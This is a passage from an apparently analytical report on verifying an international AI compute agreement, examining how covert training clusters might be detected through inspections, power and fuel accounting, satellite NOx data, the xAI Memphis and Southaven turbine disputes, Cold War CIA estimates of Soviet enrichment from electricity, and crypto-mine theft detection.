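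The owner might try to remove the chips before inspectors get in. The 50,000 H100s in a 100 MW hall would fill about 6,250 servers weighing around 800 tonnes, or 40 truckloads. Guards who reached the exits in time would have a good chance of noticing that many trucks. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would fit on one truck. Emptying the 100 MW hall would still leave transformers, heavy cables and cooling pipes that the host would have to explain.

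No member of the convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how effective managed access would be against a determined host. Routine inspections have a long record, including at military depots. Three of the nine bases that the Army is now offering to developers (Blue Grass in Kentucky, Pine Bluff in Arkansas and Tooele in Utah) once stored chemical weapons, and international inspectors monitored the destruction of those stocks.

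Nuclear arms treaties went further in some respects. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that inspectors there mostly made simple measurements. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

The inspectors could also count covered racks in a computer hall, but they would learn less from the count. One rack might hold 16 or 32 H100s, while a newer Nvidia rack holds 72 faster chips and draws about 120 kilowatts. The inspectors would also need to know the power supplied to each rack. The NSA fought to keep even the Utah center's water use secret, so intelligence agencies would probably resist sharing such figures.

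The IAEA's experience at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, shows the limits of partial access. Iran let inspectors visit selected buildings there in 2005, and their samples contained no nuclear material. The agency later learned of a suspected explosives-test chamber in a building the inspectors had not visited. It asked to see that building in 2012, but Iran refused, and satellite images showed demolition and earth-moving around it. When Iranian technicians took samples there in 2015 under the agency's supervision, laboratories found two particles of processed uranium, too little to settle the matter. AI chips removed from a building would leave even less evidence.

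Some governments have kept their military sites out of inspections altogether. The United States accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, but excluded activities of direct national security significance. If an AI agreement had the same exclusion, almost any base could safely host a covert cluster, even if the base's electricity use clearly pointed to one.

Managed access could reveal an undeclared hall, but inspectors couldn't use it to learn what a classified supercomputer like El Capitan had been computing. A covered machine looks the same whether it is simulating nuclear weapons or training an AI system. Negotiators could limit the number of AI-capable chips in classified machines or require checks built into the chips. Baker argues that states would have to develop such checks in advance and make them secure, affordable and able to protect the user's secrets.

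## Does generating power on site remove the evidence?

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a cluster of any size can escape meter readings and grid balances if it has its own generators. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make such generators look normal. This is already happening in the United States. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gas-fired capacity in development there to power data centers directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189,000 MW.

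However, generators leave their own evidence. If the owner of the 100 MW hall builds a gas plant with an efficiency of 40%, the plant has to burn 250 MW of fuel. The 150 MW that does not become electricity leaves the generators as heat, mostly in the exhaust, and the cluster turns the other 100 MW into heat as well. The site therefore releases two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power, and it also needs a fuel supply, turbines and exhaust stacks.

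### What can a verifier observe at a gas plant?

| Evidence | What a 100 MW gas plant produces or needs | Approximate limit of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 600,000 cubic meters of gas a day | Obvious at the site's own gas meter, invisible in national totals |
| Turbines | 4 to 9 trailer-mounted units | Countable in satellite images with 50-centimeter detail |
| Exhaust heat | 150 MW | Thermal cameras on aircraft can show which turbines are hot |
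| Nitrogen oxides | 46 kg an hour, or 4 kg with the best controls | About 100 kg an hour from space |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.44 million tonnes a year | Mostly plants that emit several million tonnes a year |

The fuel supply is the hardest evidence to avoid. The plant would burn as much gas as more than 100,000 American homes. Without a pipeline, it would need about 20 tanker trucks of diesel or liquefied gas every day, compared with two for a 10 MW cluster. Twenty trucks a day would look odd at most sites.

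Pipeline companies know how much gas they deliver to each large customer, and in the United States some of their records are public. Qiang and colleagues used these records to study the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2. The site's contracted pipeline capacity rose on May 7, 2026, the same month the turbines' total capacity reached 1,500 MW. A verifier could also estimate a plant's electrical output from its gas deliveries. If the plant is 35% to 42% efficient, 250 MW of gas would generate 88 to 105 MW of electricity. Few other countries publish such records, and a chemical works or steel plant that already burns a lot of gas could mask the extra fuel, much as a smelter masks extra electricity use.

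Turbine orders are weaker evidence. Three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make most of the world's large gas turbines, so a verifier could ask them for their customer lists. But a 100 MW plant needs only a few small turbines, and owners can lease or resell those. Qiang and colleagues describe nine turbines that the government of South Australia installed as an emergency plant in 2017. By 2022 the turbines were at two other power stations. The company that leases turbines to the Southaven site described its contract in filings to American financial regulators, but a state-owned supplier would not have to do so.

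### Can satellites see the exhaust?

Burning gas in a turbine produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure by the sunlight it absorbs. Qiang and colleagues found that nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the Southaven turbines was about 50% higher from April to July 2026 than on the same days and at the same hours in the two previous years. This was the most anomalous increase at any of 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020. They also searched the contiguous United States for lasting increases without assuming where the sources were. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the search that produced a ranking, and only a wildfire in Colorado ranked higher. A verifier could therefore find a plant like this without being told where to look.

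The plant was very large and mostly lacked selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a standard control that removes most NOx from the exhaust. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines emitted about 0.46 kg of NOx per MWh without SCR and about 0.04 kg with it. They put the detection limit at this site at about 100 kg an hour. At those rates, a plant would have to generate about 220 MW without SCR, or about 2,500 MW with it, to be detectable, so the 100 MW plant would not be detected in either case.

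*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about clean plants. Gauld and colleagues first detected the Southaven plume in December 2025, about four months after the first turbines arrived. Mississippi has since permitted 41 permanent turbines with SCR at the site. Their total capacity is around 1,200 MW, according to Scientific American. Gauld and colleagues calculate that these turbines would emit 47 kg of NOx an hour, too little for their method to detect. That plant could run and cool about 600,000 H100s.

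Satellite data are also a poor guide to how much electricity a plant generates. Gauld and colleagues estimate average emissions of 870 kg an hour after February 2026, while Qiang and colleagues calculate 216 kg an hour for April to July from the types of turbine and their running times. The gas deliveries support a figure close to the lower one. A verifier who divided the higher figure by an emission rate of 0.46 kg per MWh would conclude that the site was generating about 1,900 MW, more than all its turbines could produce. Nitrogen dioxide is good evidence that a large new source exists, but gas deliveries are a much better measure of its size.

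Carbon dioxide is harder to detect because the atmosphere already contains so much of it. Even a large coal plant's plume typically raises the amount in a column of air by 1% or less. Satellites have measured emissions from individual coal plants, but the 100 MW gas plant emits less than a tenth as much as the largest of them.

### How many turbines were running in Memphis?

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, began installing gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, soon after the project's announcement in June 2024. Residents noticed them. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, asked the county health department for the permits and learned that there were none, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

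Aerial photographs that SELC obtained that spring showed 35 turbines. The group put their total capacity at 421 MW, Oil & Gas Watch reports. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said he had been in contact with xAI and that only 15 were on, with the rest stored at the site, according to e-mc2.gr's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*. On April 24, SELC obtained thermal images from another flight, which showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat.

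At full output, 15 turbines would produce about 180 MW and 33 about 400 MW. The difference is enough to run and cool more than 100,000 H100s, so the disputed load was as large as many covert clusters. Ordinary photographs couldn't settle the dispute because a stored turbine looks much like a working one. The thermal images were strong evidence against the mayor's account, since a stored turbine should be about as cool as its surroundings. But they showed only one moment, and a hot turbine may be running well below full power.

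Local officials and a speaker defending xAI in a webinar quoted by Willison (2025) also argued that an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Patrick Anderson, an SELC attorney, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway (Fortune, 2025). On June 17, 2025, SELC gave notice on behalf of the civil-rights group NAACP that it intended to sue. The county approved 15 turbines on July 2, and xAI removed the others. SELC says xAI removed them after its notice, while the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says xAI did so only after the county issued the permit. A satellite image from October 19 showed 12 turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

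By then xAI was installing turbines at Southaven, about 1.5 km from Colossus 2 and across the state line. The first public sign that they were running came in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise. In late January 2026, reporters flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site and found 15 of 27 turbines operating without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. xAI did not answer their questions. Mississippi's environmental regulator said the turbines needed no permit because they stood on trailers and were therefore mobile. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had just said in a new rule that such turbines did need permits, but it referred questions about them to local authorities.

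The site kept growing and had 69 turbines by August. The NAACP sued in April, and on October 30 federal judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules but has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

An international verifier would have a harder job than SELC or the reporters, who already knew where the turbines were and could fly over them. A state can refuse to let foreign aircraft into its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Satellites can replace some of those flights. The best commercial thermal satellites show details about 3.5 meters across, roughly the size of a small turbine's exhaust stack. Landsat's free thermal images have 100-meter pixels, so a few hot stacks blend into their surroundings.

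### Captive coal plants at Chinese smelters

The evidence is much less useful at a site that already has a power plant. Many Chinese aluminum smelters run on captive plants, which belong to the smelter's owner and mainly serve its factories. For years these plants supplied more than half of the electricity for Chinese aluminum, mostly from coal, but the share has fallen as companies have moved production to provinces with hydropower.

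Suppose the 800 MW smelter has a captive coal plant with an efficiency of 38%. It burns about 7,900 tonnes of coal a day and emits over 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the plant had spare capacity, adding the 100 MW hall would raise both figures by one eighth, which means about 1,000 extra tonnes of coal a day, or a dozen or so more rail wagons. The verifier would see somewhat more coal and emissions, but no new stack, type of fuel or plume. A satellite estimate of one plant's emissions is rarely accurate enough to reveal a change of that size.

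The Chinese government has had trouble controlling these sites. Shandong Weiqiao, one of the world's largest aluminum producers, has long run its smelters on a private grid, separate from the national one. In 2017 the authorities made it close 2.68 million tonnes a year of smelting capacity that lacked proper approval. At full output, those smelters would draw about 4,300 MW. Nobody had hidden them, but the case shows that a government's list of approved plants can omit loads far larger than a covert cluster's.

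### How would fuel accounting help?

A verifier without a grid meter to read can estimate a captive plant's electricity from its coal:

Unexplained electricity = (coal burned × heat content × efficiency) − (aluminum output × specific energy consumption)

The coal burned is the opening stock plus deliveries minus the closing stock, and each term adds some uncertainty. The coal errors in this table are assumptions for a well-run plant. The last error listed is the 9 MW calculated earlier for a smelter compared with its own past.

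| Source of error | Assumed error | Equivalent load |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of coal burned | 1% | 8 MW |
| Heat content of the coal | 2% | 16 MW |
| Efficiency of the power plant | 2% | 16 MW |
| Smelter's own electricity needs | About 1% | 9 MW |
| All four combined | | About 26 MW |

Under the nuclear inspectors' rule of 3.3 standard deviations, this balance would reliably detect loads only above about 85 MW, compared with 30 MW for a good electricity meter. Fuel accounting would therefore detect the 100 MW hall but could easily miss a 50 MW one.

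Inspectors would have to survey the coal stocks as well as the alumina, because a pile that holds 20 days of coal for the smelter could supply the hall for more than five months. Many captive plants also sell electricity or send steam to an alumina refinery, and the operator would have to account for both. The balance has to be calculated separately for each plant, because on a private grid supplying 10,000 MW, a 2% error is 200 MW, enough to hide two of these halls.

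As with alumina, delivery records are most convincing when the owner doesn't control them, but some plants take coal by conveyor from a mine next door and may have no such records.

An agreement could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring a sealed meter on every generator at a large host site. Inspectors could then compare generation with aluminum output as accurately as they could at a smelter on the public grid. They would still need the coal accounts, but for a simpler check. If the plant burned much more coal than its metered generators could have used, the owner might have left a generator off the list.

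### Nuclear and hydroelectric supply

A nuclear plant needs so little fuel that a verifier could learn almost nothing about its load from fuel deliveries. Generating 100 MW for a year takes roughly 2 tonnes of enriched uranium, which would fit on one truck. But the world has only about 440 power reactors, all well known, and the IAEA already checks the fuel at most of those outside the nuclear-armed states. A verifier could estimate a reactor's output from its operating records and the heat it releases, then ask where the electricity went. Naval and other military reactors would be harder to check because governments keep them out of ordinary inspections.

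Hydroelectric plants burn no fuel, so they have no exhaust. Their output depends on how much water passes through the turbines and how far it falls. With a drop of 100 meters, generating 100 MW takes about 113 cubic meters a second. Satellites can measure the level of a reservoir, but not how much of the water leaving it went through the turbines. If a dam has always supplied a smelter directly, its owner could switch some of the power to chips without any visible change at the dam. The verifier would then have to rely on meters at the power station or on the smelter's aluminum output.

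## What did electricity reveal about secret uranium enrichment?

Intelligence agencies have used electricity to measure hidden industrial plants before. In the 1950s, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb material contains about 90%. The first large Soviet plants increased the share of uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through a series of thousands of porous barriers. Gas containing the lighter uranium-235 passes through each barrier slightly more often. The pumps ran day and night, so a diffusion plant drew a large, steady amount of power, much like a training cluster.

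A diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses. An analyst who knew the plant's power use and efficiency could estimate how much enriched uranium it made, and from that how many bombs it could supply.

### Reading a censored photograph

Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA made one such estimate. In August 1958, CIA engineer Charles Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room in Sverdlovsk. Dispatchers there ran the power grid of the Urals, where several of the main Soviet nuclear plants were. A diagram of the grid covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off the diagram's edges.

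Reeves had once controlled the Boston area's power supply from a similar room, but he had never seen a Soviet one and did not know what the symbols meant. The Soviet government classified information about electricity in the Urals. He could get only two serious studies of the whole network, both 1944 intelligence reports for the German general staff.

Reeves began with a long panel in one corner, which had the same arrangement of lines as a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm. Soviet publications had also described two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk. Reeves could follow those lines across the wall, identify the next panel and continue from there. He could check some of his guesses against the report of a British delegation, which had counted eight turbine generators at one power station in 1957 and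 five at another. The panels he had assigned to those stations had eight and five dots.

The picture showed only part of the network. The technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the picture showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. A book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached not Sverdlovsk but Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a gaseous diffusion plant. He concluded that both lines ran to Verkh-Neyvinsk and only one continued to Sverdlovsk. Photographs from American camera balloons that had drifted over the Soviet Union helped him confirm other routes.

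Reeves later counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals among his sources, along with 4 reports of delegation visits, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He had his estimates by April 1959. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | Result of the U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, uranium enrichment | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
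| Kyshtym, plutonium production | 150 MW, plus or minus 30% | Clouds hid the site |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, purpose then unknown | Up to 100 MW | Substations as predicted; a nuclear weapons factory and store |

The true load at Verkh-Neyvinsk was therefore about 900 MW, well within Reeves's margin of 150 MW either way. This was remarkable for someone with no access to the country's meters. But it is only one estimate that was checked, from a case the CIA chose to publish, and Lowenhaupt remarks that analysts seldom get such confirmation. With that margin, the same method would not have shown whether somebody had added a 100 MW hall to the plant.

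### Tracing lines and subtracting ordinary use

Reeves estimated electricity use from the power lines. A power station's output leaves through its lines, so if they lead to only a few large users, those users must be taking most of it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), a study of aircraft and satellite photographs, put the Nizhnyaya Tura station at about 550 MW. A balloon photograph had shown that the station's 220-kilovolt lines bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, and Reeves concluded that the station existed to supply the two nuclear sites. If the nearer site took 100 MW, up to 450 MW was left for Verkh-Neyvinsk. The rest of the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant's power had to come from other stations, and Reeves counted ten high-voltage lines in all.

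The CIA's economists estimated how much electricity the Urals generated in a year, subtracted what ordinary factories, railroads and towns would need, and attributed the remainder to the nuclear sites. As in an energy balance with uncertain losses, a small percentage error in the amount subtracted can cause a large percentage error in the remainder. The Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity around 1960. If ordinary users took an average of 4,000 MW and the economists knew this to within 5%, the remainder would still be uncertain by 200 MW, more than the whole load that Reeves estimated for Kyshtym.

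An aluminum smelter at Kamensk, on the same grid, made it harder to estimate the nuclear sites' electricity use by subtraction. A local power station mainly supplied the smelter, and the photographic study gives that station's reported capacity as 400 MW. If the smelter used 300 MW and the economists misjudged that by 20%, their figure for the nuclear sites would be wrong by 60 MW. They could have reduced the error with a good estimate of the smelter's aluminum output, as a verifier would do today.

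Reeves could separate the smelter's electricity use from the enrichment plant's because different lines fed them. The 220-kilovolt line from Chelyabinsk apparently passed Kamensk without connecting there. If the Soviet government had put the enrichment plant inside the smelter's fence, the lines would have ended at the same substation and Reeves could have estimated only their combined use. Analysts would face the same problem with a covert AI cluster at a working smelter.

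Subtracting known uses from an area's electricity supply can also leave a remainder that analysts can't explain. In 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center searched the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might account for its large power supply. It found none, though clouds hid much of the ground. The analysts also traced two probable 110-kilovolt lines into a cloud-covered area near the town of Arti, where their maps showed no industry that would need them. They could identify where to look next, but couldn't determine what the electricity was for.

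### What did the CIA miss?

Reeves was sizing sites that the CIA already knew about or suspected. The agency found the enrichment plant near Tomsk, in Siberia, by other means. Lowenhaupt recounts in *Mission to Birch Woods* that a German prisoner who had worked there as a tailor remembered 12,000 penal laborers arriving to build something in a fenced area, which his supervisor told him would be an atomic plant. American laboratories also found traces of slightly enriched uranium on another former Tomsk resident's fur hat. A U-2 then photographed the site in August 1957, where the tailor had said it would be. The site's diffusion plant was about one-sixth the size of the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which drew about 2,000 MW.

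Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes how the Soviet government kept such plants secret by building them in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps. Secrecy even determined the site of the plutonium complex near Kyshtym. In 1945 the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, warned that cooling towers at the proposed site would give off conspicuous steam, especially in winter. He recommended a lakeside site, where the water could cool the reactors without towers. When others objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, he replied that the area had many similar lakes.

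These measures did not hide the big plants for long. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced bomb material and had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants. It did not know how efficient the plants were, so its estimates of how much uranium they produced remained very uncertain.

Later research shows how large that error could be. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium with how far the plant enriches it. Western diffusion plants typically used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU. At that rate, a plant drawing 900 MW all year would produce about 3.3 million SWU. But in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, Podvig (2011) estimates that the site's capacity was only 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and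 about 1.8 million in 1962. An analyst who knew the exact load but assumed Western efficiency would therefore have overestimated the plant's output by a factor of roughly two to four.

A verifier who did not know which chips a cluster used could make a similar mistake, because Colossus 2's hardware provides about three times as much computing per megawatt as Huawei's.

### Centrifuges inside the diffusion plants

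A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning the gas in a tall rotor at very high speed, which pushes the heavier isotope toward the wall. Modern machines use about 50 kWh per SWU, roughly a fiftieth of what diffusion needs. A plant with a capacity of 1 million SWU a year would draw 274 MW with diffusion and about 6 MW with centrifuges:

1,000,000 × 2,400 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 274 MW

1,000,000 × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 6 MW

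The Soviet Union began switching to centrifuges at the site Reeves had studied. A pilot plant with about 2,400 centrifuges started up there in 1957, two years before he finished his study. Podvig puts its capacity at 1,500 SWU a year. Even if it used ten times as much electricity per SWU as modern centrifuges, it would have drawn less than 0.1 MW, at a site that drew 900 MW. Nothing about the pilot plant could therefore be learned from Reeves's estimate, even if the estimate was nearly right.

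The first large centrifuge plant followed, starting up in 1962–64 according to Bukharin and in 1964–66 according to Podvig. Podvig estimates that it added about 720,000 SWU a year, or 40% of the site's capacity at the time. Modern centrifuges would draw about 4 MW to produce that much. Early centrifuges were less efficient, but even if they used five times as much electricity per SWU, the plant would have drawn only about 20 MW, or 2% of the load that Reeves had found.

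American analysts did not notice that the Soviet Union was enriching uranium with centrifuges. In a 1964 national intelligence estimate, they judged significant production by centrifuges unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had such a large diffusion complex. The Soviet authorities encouraged this belief. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet program, patented a centrifuge in the West, they decided not to object because objecting would have revealed their interest in the technology.

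The change from diffusion to centrifuges took about three decades. Soviet engineers put many of the centrifuges in the old diffusion halls, and the last diffusion equipment stopped in the early 1990s. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) reports that electricity use for enrichment fell about tenfold while capacity rose two- to threefold. Electricity per SWU therefore fell by a factor of 20 to 30, which is less than the fiftyfold difference in the usual figures, but this is a rough estimate and covers plants that had used more than one kind of centrifuge.

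### Why did an unfinished power supply mislead analysts in China?

An unfinished power supply can also mislead analysts. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), a US intelligence estimate, assessed the diffusion plant at Lanzhou. The hydroelectric station meant to supply the plant was unfinished. Photographs showed two transmission lines, only one of which looked complete, and 2 of a probable 38 transformers beside the main building. The building also seemed to have at most half the floor area needed to make weapon-grade uranium. The analysts concluded that China could not make it there before 1966, and more likely not until 1968 or 1969.

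China's first bomb, tested in October 1964, contained highly enriched uranium. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, writes that this startled American officials, who could not identify the source. The uranium came from Lanzhou. The analysts were right that the power supply there was unfinished, but they gave too much weight to that and to the size of the building.

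Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one simple bomb does not take much electricity. It requires roughly 5,000 SWU, or 12,000 MWh by diffusion at the Western rate, which averages about 1.4 MW over a year. A real diffusion plant would draw much more, because its long chain of pumps has to keep running however little it produces, but it could make this amount without its full planned supply. Likewise, a covert cluster could start training in the first finished hall while most of the site's transformers were still missing.

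### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Electricity should have been most useful as a clue in Iraq, which used a method that needs at least as much power per SWU as diffusion. Its plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was meant to separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets in machines called calutrons. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then largely abandoned them for enrichment. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither the Americans nor the Russians expected anyone to revive such an outdated technology.

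The Federation of American Scientists describes Tarmiya as a huge facility for 90 separators, eight of which began running in September 1990. It had no visible electrical equipment large enough for such a plant. Inspectors later found that an underground 30-kilovolt line connected it to a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq also built its own power supplies for the separators because it feared that buying them abroad would expose the program.

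UN inspectors uncovered the plant only after the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. At full power, a 150 MW load would have been about 3% of Iraq's 1990 peak demand of roughly 5,000 MW. With eight separators running, the load was probably far smaller, so a foreign analyst could hardly have found it in national totals. But the substation was large enough to raise questions, and an analyst who listed Iraq's big substations and checked what each one supplied might have found Tarmiya. This suggests that monitoring an AI agreement should include tracing power from the grid to its users, as well as looking for transformers beside suspicious buildings.

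No public account credits electricity with the discovery of Iran's centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow or North Korea's at Yongbyon. An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz in August 2002. The American, British and French leaders announced the plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years. North Korea showed its centrifuge hall to the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker in November 2010. It had built the hall in an existing building within about a year and a half of expelling inspectors. His hosts told him that it held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year.

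The next table applies the two standard rates to these cases. The Fordow figure assumes 3,000 centrifuges, the number Iran declared, at about one SWU each.

| Plant | Capacity, SWU a year | Load with diffusion | Load with efficient centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial plant | 1,000,000 | 274 MW | 6 MW |
| Yongbyon, 2010 | 8,000 | 2.2 MW | 46 kilowatts |
| One simple bomb a year | 5,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 kilowatts |
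| Fordow, as designed | 3,000 | 0.8 MW | 17 kilowatts |

Iranian and North Korean machines use more electricity than the best commercial ones, and the buildings also need cooling and ventilation. But even ten times the figures in the last column would be less than 0.5 MW at Yongbyon and 0.2 MW at Fordow. Thousands of workshops and office buildings each draw that much. Bukharin considers centrifuges the technology of choice for a small secret plant partly because they need so little power and cooling.

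A plant with good centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year while drawing about as much power as the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

### Will AI's electricity signal fade as well?

A single change of process made uranium enrichment about fifty times more efficient. AI training is becoming more efficient through better chips and better algorithms, which have very different consequences for a verifier.

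Pilz and colleagues attribute the 1.34-fold yearly gain in computing per watt almost entirely to more efficient chips. At that rate, a fiftyfold improvement takes about 13 years:

ln 50 ÷ ln 1.34 ≈ 13.4

Algorithms have improved much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimated the gain in December 2025 at about sixfold a year, twice the figure that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, the computing needed for a given capability falls to a fiftieth in just over two years. The last column of the table shows how soon a 100 MW load would fall below 30 MW, the smallest extra load that output accounting could reliably detect at an 800 MW smelter with a known history.

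| Source of improvement | Yearly gain | Time to a fiftyfold gain | Time for 100 MW to fall to 30 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.34 | 13 years | 4 years |
| Algorithms alone, lower estimate | 3 | 3.6 years | 13 months |
| Algorithms alone, Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.2 years | 8 months |
| Chips and algorithms, Ho and colleagues | 8 | 1.9 years | 7 months |

If the agreement sets a fixed ceiling on compute, only the first row matters, because better algorithms do not change how much electricity a run of 10^27 FLOP takes. Meters that can enforce that ceiling now should remain useful for some years. If the ceiling has to come down to keep a particular capability out of reach, the faster rates apply.

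So far AI developers have used efficiency gains to build larger systems. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, even as computing per watt improved. Anyone secretly keeping up with those systems would need a larger and more visible cluster each year. By contrast, a bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium, so better centrifuges make an enrichment plant easier to hide. An agreement that stopped the growth of the largest declared clusters would make AI more like uranium. A violator could then gain an advantage with a cluster of fixed size, or reach a fixed capability with a smaller cluster each year.

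Better algorithms would also be easier to adopt than centrifuges were. The first large Soviet centrifuge plant needed about 700,000 machines, according to a figure Podvig cites, and the factories that made them could have exposed the program. A better training algorithm can run on chips already in place. A verifier could not tell from electricity readings whether a covert cluster's operator was obeying the draft treaty's ban on much of the research into such algorithms.

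## What has the search for illegal cryptocurrency mines shown?

Secret enrichment plants are few, and the best-documented searches for them are decades old. Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines are more numerous and more recent, and their targets are hidden computers. Mining machines make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the first miner to find it earns new coins. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap, subsidized or easy to steal.

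### Stolen power in Malaysia

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays for the electricity and pays taxes. *RM5bil lost to power theft* (Khoo and Yunus) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), found electricity theft at 14,489 premises from 2020 to 2025 and lost RM5.14 billion (about US$1.25 billion), mostly to miners. *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (Bernama, 2026) cites a more recent official estimate of RM700 million a year. At about half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is 1.4 TWh a year, or an average load of 160 MW.

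That load is spread over thousands of shops and houses. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) cites a deputy minister's count of 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. A recent machine draws about 3.3 kilowatts, so a site with 25 of them would draw about 80 kilowatts.

These figures also suggest that a mine runs for roughly a year before TNB finds it. The average loss per premises is about RM355,000, or 710,000 kilowatt-hours, which an 80-kilowatt site would use in a year. A few very large thefts may be raising the average, so the typical mine may not last that long. In July 2026, police in Johor raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for only about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026).

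The Johor miners had earned between S$25,200 and S$31,500, or roughly RM80,000 to RM100,000, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026). At RM0.50 per kilowatt-hour, a month's electricity for 71 recent machines would have cost about RM84,000, so paying for it would have left little or no profit.

To find mines, TNB has been testing meters on neighborhood transformers, which let it compare the electricity supplied to a few streets with the amount recorded by customers' meters. If a transformer delivers 400 kilowatts and a mine takes 80 without paying, the customers' meters record 20% less than the transformer supplied, whereas ordinary losses at this level are only a few percent.

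Malay Mail (2026) reports that detected thefts among customers with smart meters rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. The energy minister credited the new meters for the increase, but TNB was also installing more of them, so some of it may have come from checking more customers. The 5,133 cases over those five years cost TNB RM41 million, or about RM8,000 each, so most were probably small thefts unrelated to mining.

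Police and TNB also use simpler methods. *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, by Weeks, Chan and Ismail, describes drones that detect unexpected heat and handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained about strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the sound of their machines. *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms*, by Yunus and Yusof, reports that TNB also encourages tip-offs and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises. The official totals do not separate cases by method, so we can't tell from them which method works best.

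### Iranian mines that pose as factories

Iran's estimates of its illegal mining vary widely. By February 2025, the national power company, Tavanir, had seized more than 240,000 machines that drew about 800 MW, according to IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). A Tavanir official quoted by Iran International estimated that about 700,000 more were still running, drawing about 2,000 MW. If that estimate is right, Tavanir had found only about a quarter of the machines.

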